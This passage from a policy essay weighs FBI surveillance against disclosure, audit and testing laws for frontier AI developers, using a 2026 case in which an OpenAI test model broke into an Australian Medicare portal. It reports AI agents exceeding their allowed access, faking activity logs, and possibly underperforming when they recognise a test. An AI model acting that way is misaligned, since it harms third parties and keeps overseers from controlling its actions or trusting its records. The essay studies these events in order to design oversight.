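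An inspector who comes across evidence of a crime can pass it to the police. But officials cannot use a safety inspection as a pretext for a criminal search, so the FBI could not send an agent along to look through the engineers' email.

### A developer that hides its model

One objection to disclosure laws is that the Delaware company's managers, who are already hiding their model, would not report it just because the law required it. Well-meaning developers would comply, but the government would learn less about the developers it most needs to watch.

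This is a serious problem for a law that relies only on reports. A law that also provided for audits and protected whistleblowers would make hiding a model much harder. The managers would have to deceive an auditor, keep their records consistent and trust every engineer who knew about the model to stay silent. If inspectors could test the company's models directly, the managers would also have to hide this one from them.

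A reporting duty would also give the FBI something to investigate. Concealing a material fact from the government through a "trick, scheme, or device" is a federal crime, but courts have generally required proof that the person had a legal duty to disclose the fact. The Delaware managers have no such federal duty today. If the FRONTIER Act gave them one and they deliberately submitted a misleading report, a judge could issue a search warrant for their test records. No court has considered this reading of how the two statutes would fit together. The concealment crime would not by itself justify a wiretap, because it does not appear to be on the wiretap law's list of crimes that can.

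Surveillance does not solve the problem of hidden models very well either. Unlike a mandatory audit, a surveillance order would require the FBI to have some reason to suspect the company before applying, and a company that hides its model successfully gives no such reason.

Some developers could still fall outside a disclosure law. The FRONTIER Act applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI development. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If training becomes cheaper, a small company might build a very dangerous model without having to report it. Congress could fix this by letting the Under Secretary lower the thresholds, though that would bring more harmless companies under the law.

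### When reports reach intelligence agencies

Civil libertarians might worry more about where the reports go. Arnold and Llerena want states to share them with federal officials who can act on national security risks, and they criticize state laws that restrict such sharing. SB 53 already lets California pass incident reports to the federal government. Under the FRONTIER Act, audit reports would go to the Attorney General, who supervises the FBI.

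An intelligence agency that received such a report would not be intercepting anything, so it would not need a FISA order. FISA's rules on deleting information about Americans would not apply either, although the agency's own procedures would. The government could therefore gather detailed information about an American company that it could not lawfully wiretap.

A similar dispute arose over a 2015 law that encouraged companies to share cyberattack information with the government. Senator Wyden warned that without adequate privacy protections it would be "a surveillance bill by another name". Congress responded to such concerns by requiring companies to remove irrelevant personal information and by limiting how the government could use the rest.

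Disclosure is only partly comparable to surveillance for the company, which would write the report, know who was supposed to receive it and be able to contest the rule. A FISA target normally has none of these advantages. Disclosure laws could still allow some secrecy. According to PolicyRisk, the FRONTIER Act would exempt verifiers' reports from public records requests. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder for outsiders to see how officials use the reports.

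The company's customers have more reason to worry. In Ortega's example, a developer discovers that someone has used its model to plan a phishing attack on employees of an electricity grid. The developer tells the government who the person is and later hands over a complete log of their conversation with the model. Today, an investigator would usually need a search warrant to get that log. If an incident report could include it, the government could read a customer's conversations without a judge's approval, and the customer might never find out.

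Congress could prevent this by requiring reports to describe the model's behavior and, except in emergencies, leave out customers' messages. Investigators who wanted the messages would still need a warrant. Congress could also bar intelligence agencies from searching the reports for information about particular Americans, and require the Commerce Department to record each time it shared a report. None of these rules would stop the government from learning that a model could take down a power grid.

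## Where the views part and what the evidence says

The choice between secret surveillance and disclosure laws depends partly on whether AI companies promptly tell officials about dangerous events. If they do, the government has little reason to spy on them. If they don't, the choice also depends on how officials have used similar powers and whether a wiretap would have shown officials what they needed to know.

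### How long officials waited

The best-documented delay of 2026 happened in Australia. In June, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find the government's spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI wanted the model to use published statistics, but the model found a way to run commands on a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance program, and retrieved internal files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model read anyone's medical records.

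Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that a minister gave to the Australian parliament. The break-in took place early on June 19 Australian time, still June 18 in the United States. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff opened the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear about the email until nine days after OpenAI sent it.

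| Period | Length | Who knew | Whether a wiretap on OpenAI's staff could have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | Up to 54 days | Apparently nobody | No, because the staff had nothing to write about |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 days | OpenAI | Yes, if the FBI was already listening |
| September 10 to 19 | 9 days | OpenAI, then part of Services Australia | No, because the agency already had the email |

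OpenAI did not know about the break-in for most of this time. It found the evidence only because the attack on Hugging Face in July led it to review billions of old training and test runs. Before that review, FBI agents would not have learned anything about Medicare even by reading every email at the company.

The 29 days in August and September are better evidence for secret surveillance, because OpenAI knew about the break-in and kept quiet. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week before the company notified the government, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The email was also incomplete. It described a "security vulnerability" and said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. In a statement later that month, the company listed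 credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more by then, but a government that relies on a company's first account can be misled.

Because of the delay, the flaw in the portal was still there when Services Australia's staff investigated in mid-September, 88 days after the model had used it. Anyone else who found it in that time could have got in the same way.

But the FBI could have shortened the delay only if it had been monitoring OpenAI's staff by August, and the Hugging Face attack had not given it clear legal grounds to start. Even with a wiretap, the FBI would have had to decide whether to warn Australia at once and risk revealing that it was listening. A law requiring OpenAI to report the break-in within 72 hours of discovering it would have produced a report by August 15, nearly four weeks before the email. American officials would then have had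 to pass the report to Australia, but doing so would not have risked exposing a wiretap.

OpenAI did not know at first what its models had done in the Hugging Face attack, and companies seem to have been similarly unaware in other incidents. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The earliest break-ins had gone unreported for at least three months. Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack. If it discovered the break-ins only then, a wiretap on its staff would not have revealed them much sooner.

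In September, Google confirmed an incident that had happened in May. The four-month gap alone does not show whether the company hid the incident or failed to notice it, and surveillance of its staff would have helped only if it was hiding something.

Better monitoring by the companies may do more to shorten such delays. After the Medicare incident, OpenAI began watching its models in real time during tests, with alarms for unauthorized activity on the internet. It then told the state government of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. But this is a single case, and the quick notice may also reflect the intense political pressure on OpenAI at the time and a change in its policy on when to notify people. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian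 parliamentary hearing on October 6 that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also reviewing its tests back to November 2025, so more old incidents may emerge.

Supporters of surveillance can fairly object that the public knows only about incidents that somebody disclosed or discovered. A company that found something dangerous and told no one would not appear in this record. The known incidents are also mostly break-ins, which leave traces on someone else's computer. The Delaware company's model has never attacked anything, so no victim could notice it. The record is therefore least informative about the kind of company a new surveillance power would be meant for.

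Reporting laws could produce better evidence, particularly if they required companies to state when an event happened and when they discovered it. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a duty to report break-ins by their agents, and acknowledged that for now they decide whether to report them (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced in November that Australia would impose such a duty. However, Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) points out that the published recommendation is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting. According to HeadTopics, companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, which would give them a reason not to wait.

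If auditors or whistleblowers later found that companies were hiding discoveries the law required them to report, the case for secret surveillance would become much stronger. If companies reported problems within days of finding them but took months to find them, the government would do better to require real-time monitoring.

### Whether officials would abuse the power

Opponents of a new power can point to the FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The FBI suspected him of working with Russia and obtained four successive FISA orders against him from judges who heard only the government's side. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications, and an FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email.

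An AI developer would be in a similar position. Its staff would have many innocent foreign contacts that the government could make look suspicious in its application to the court, and nobody from the company would be there to explain them.

The inspector general found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had led the FBI to open its investigation of Page's contacts with Russia. In 2020 the inspector general checked 25 FISA applications from other cases and found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all of them, although the Justice Department later concluded that most were minor. Carelessness is therefore at least as realistic a worry as political bias, and a company that the FBI wiretapped by mistake would lose as much privacy as one it wiretapped for political reasons.

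In the pseudonymous newsletter essay *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, which favors stricter warrant rules, Locke Step draws a more hopeful lesson from the Page case. Investigators could count the errors because FBI officials had sworn to written applications, which the inspector general could later check line by line, whereas an FBI search of the Section 702 database leaves only a log entry. This is a good reason to require a separate sworn application for each company. That requirement would be less comforting to the company, because the inspector general reported on Page's case only after the surveillance had ended.

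The FBI improperly searched Section 702 data more than 278,000 times, according to an April 2022 FISA court opinion cited in Locke Step. The searches targeted people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. From 2018 to 2024, the law also required the FBI to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages from the database in certain criminal investigations. The FBI never complied, according to Goitein's (2026) Senate testimony for the Brennan Center.

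Official figures have improved since Congress tightened the search rules in 2024. Goitein cites just over 13,000 known searches for Americans' information that year and acknowledges that the FBI's rate of violations seems to have fallen. The inspector general found that 98.6 percent of the FBI's searches for Americans followed the rules in the year to April 2025. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has told Congress that the figure is now "over 99 percent" and that the FBI audits every search twice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*.

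These percentages cover only the searches the FBI logged, which makes them less reassuring. On March 17, 2026, the FISA court approved another year of Section 702 collection but reportedly objected to filters analysts had used. An analyst could start with a large set of results and narrow it to one American's messages. The court considered this a search for that American, but the agencies had not recorded it as one, so auditors could not check whether it was justified. Eight days after the ruling, the government issued a fact sheet that credited the FBI with 98.9 percent compliance. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, citing Wired, reports that none of the seven fact sheets the government issued that month mentioned the court's objections.

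The Justice Department has reportedly appealed the ruling, which remains secret past its legal release deadline. EPIC, a privacy group, sued to get it when it was 72 days overdue (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*). Until the ruling is public, outsiders cannot tell whether the filters hid a handful of searches or many thousands. The number of improper searches has probably fallen a long way since 2022, but nobody can say exactly how far.

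Some of the bodies that might catch such problems have also weakened. In October 2025 the inspector general found that the FBI's internal auditing office was understaffed and was being merged into another division. He said he could not conclude that the FBI's problems were "entirely in the past". President Trump also fired two Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency that reviews surveillance programs. James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, writes that Trump fired them without cause.

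The two members sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington heard the case in November. Their lawyer argued that Congress showed it wanted the board to be independent when it moved the board out of the Executive Office of the President (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). If the members lose, a President who disliked a report on the surveillance of AI companies could dismiss the members who wrote it.

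Congress has narrowed another safeguard, the FISA court's outside advisers. Goitein objects that the 2024 act limited the issues they can raise and made former government officials more likely to be chosen. This would matter to an AI company because an adviser might be the only person in the courtroom to question a new reading of "foreign power" or "entity".

The government's supporters can reply that Congress is still adding safeguards. According to Banner and Backbone, the bill that the House passed in April would have the Director of National Intelligence's office conduct a monthly review of every FBI search for an American. It would also require FBI attorneys, rather than supervisors, to approve the searches, and would create criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the rules. But these reforms concern searches of messages the government already has, so they would do little to catch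 a misleading application to wiretap a developer. The FBI's compliance figures also do not measure the accuracy of applications.

A power over AI developers would also differ from Section 702 in scale. The country has only about five frontier labs, so an inspector general could read every application in full and compare it with the FBI's files. The small number is also a disadvantage, because every target would be a prominent company whose executives argue with the government about policy, as Anthropic's did with the Pentagon. We can't tell from the FBI's past errors how often a President would use such a power against a critic.

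Publishing the March ruling would show how much the compliance figures left out, and an audit that included the filtered searches would show whether the FBI now follows the rules. Neither would show how officials would use a power that does not yet exist. If Congress created one, it could make the law expire after a few years and have the inspector general check every application before Congress decides whether to renew the law.

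### What each source would reveal

Even a careful and honest FBI would gain little from a wiretap if the information it needed was elsewhere. Investigators could look for evidence of a dangerous capability in the staff's messages, the logs of what the model has done, the company's test results, and the model itself. The table compares what they would probably find in the Delaware company's case and in the Medicare case.

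| Source | A hidden ability to take down power grids | The Medicare break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Staff messages | That the managers know about the ability and are hiding it | Nothing until the staff discovered it |
| Stored logs | Attacks that the model has attempted or rehearsed | The break-in itself, if someone looked in the right place |
| Test results | How the model did on the tests that the company chose to run | Perhaps whether the model found the right answer, but not how it got it |
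| Direct access to the model | What the model can do when experts test it | That the model tends to break into websites, but not that it had broken into this one |

The staff's messages are the best evidence of what people knew and intended. If a manager at the Delaware company emailed an engineer not to mention the blackout tests to anyone in Washington, the email would be strong evidence of deliberate concealment, which tests of the model could not show. Such messages would be valuable to a prosecutor, or to a judge deciding whether a company had deceived the government.

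Intercepted communications are much weaker evidence of what a model can do. An engineer who writes that the new model "could probably take out Texas" might be reporting a test result, guessing or showing off. Managers who are hiding something can also discuss it in person.

Intercepting the company's internet traffic might not help either. In the Medicare case, the model sent its commands through the portal's public reporting page, without an account or password. To someone monitoring OpenAI's connections from outside, this would probably have looked like a visit to a government statistics site, and encryption would normally have hidden the details. Even Services Australia, which received the commands on its own server, did not notice the break-in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted investigators to find out why.

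OpenAI's stored records were far more informative. They contained the evidence for almost two months before anyone looked for it, but people who understood the company's systems had to review billions of runs to find it. FBI agents who obtained the same records with a search warrant would have to do that review without the same knowledge, unless the company helped them. The records can also be unreliable, since some of the AI agents in the Hugging Face attack faked parts of their activity logs. Logs also record only what a model has done, so if nobody has asked the Delaware company's model to attack a grid, and it has never tried on its own, the logs may contain no sign that it could.

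Test results are easier to read than logs, and they may be the quickest way to learn that a model is dangerous. But they depend heavily on what the company chooses to test. A company that tests its model on computer security in general might never find out how it performs against the control systems of an electrical utility. A score can also leave out how the model earned it. In the Medicare case, the model might have received full marks for finding the right spending figure, even though it broke into a server along the way.

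Only direct access to the model would let the government find a capability nobody at the company had looked for. Specialists could put the model in a simulated grid control room, give it a hacker's tools, and see whether it could cause a blackout. A search warrant might let agents copy the model if it was evidence of a crime, but they would still need specialized hardware and expertise to run it.

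Direct testing has limits too. A model may fail a test because the testers lacked the time or skill to get the best out of it, or because it recognized that it was being tested and performed worse. A bigger problem with the Delaware company is that its managers could hand over a weaker model and keep the dangerous one to themselves. The testers would then need records of the company's computing use, or an engineer willing to talk, to learn that a second model existed. A wiretap might also reveal it. Interception could contribute most by alerting officials to a model they didn't know about, but they would still need to test the model because interception is a poor substitute for testing.

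This comparison rests mostly on reasoning and one well-documented incident, so an experiment would be useful. A government testing office could train a model with a secret dangerous skill, give separate teams its logs, its test results or the model itself, and record which teams found the skill and how long they took. Staff messages would be harder to include, because invented emails might make the skill too easy or too hard to find. Officials could instead study real incidents to work out which record first contained a sign of the problem and when someone at the company first wrote about it.
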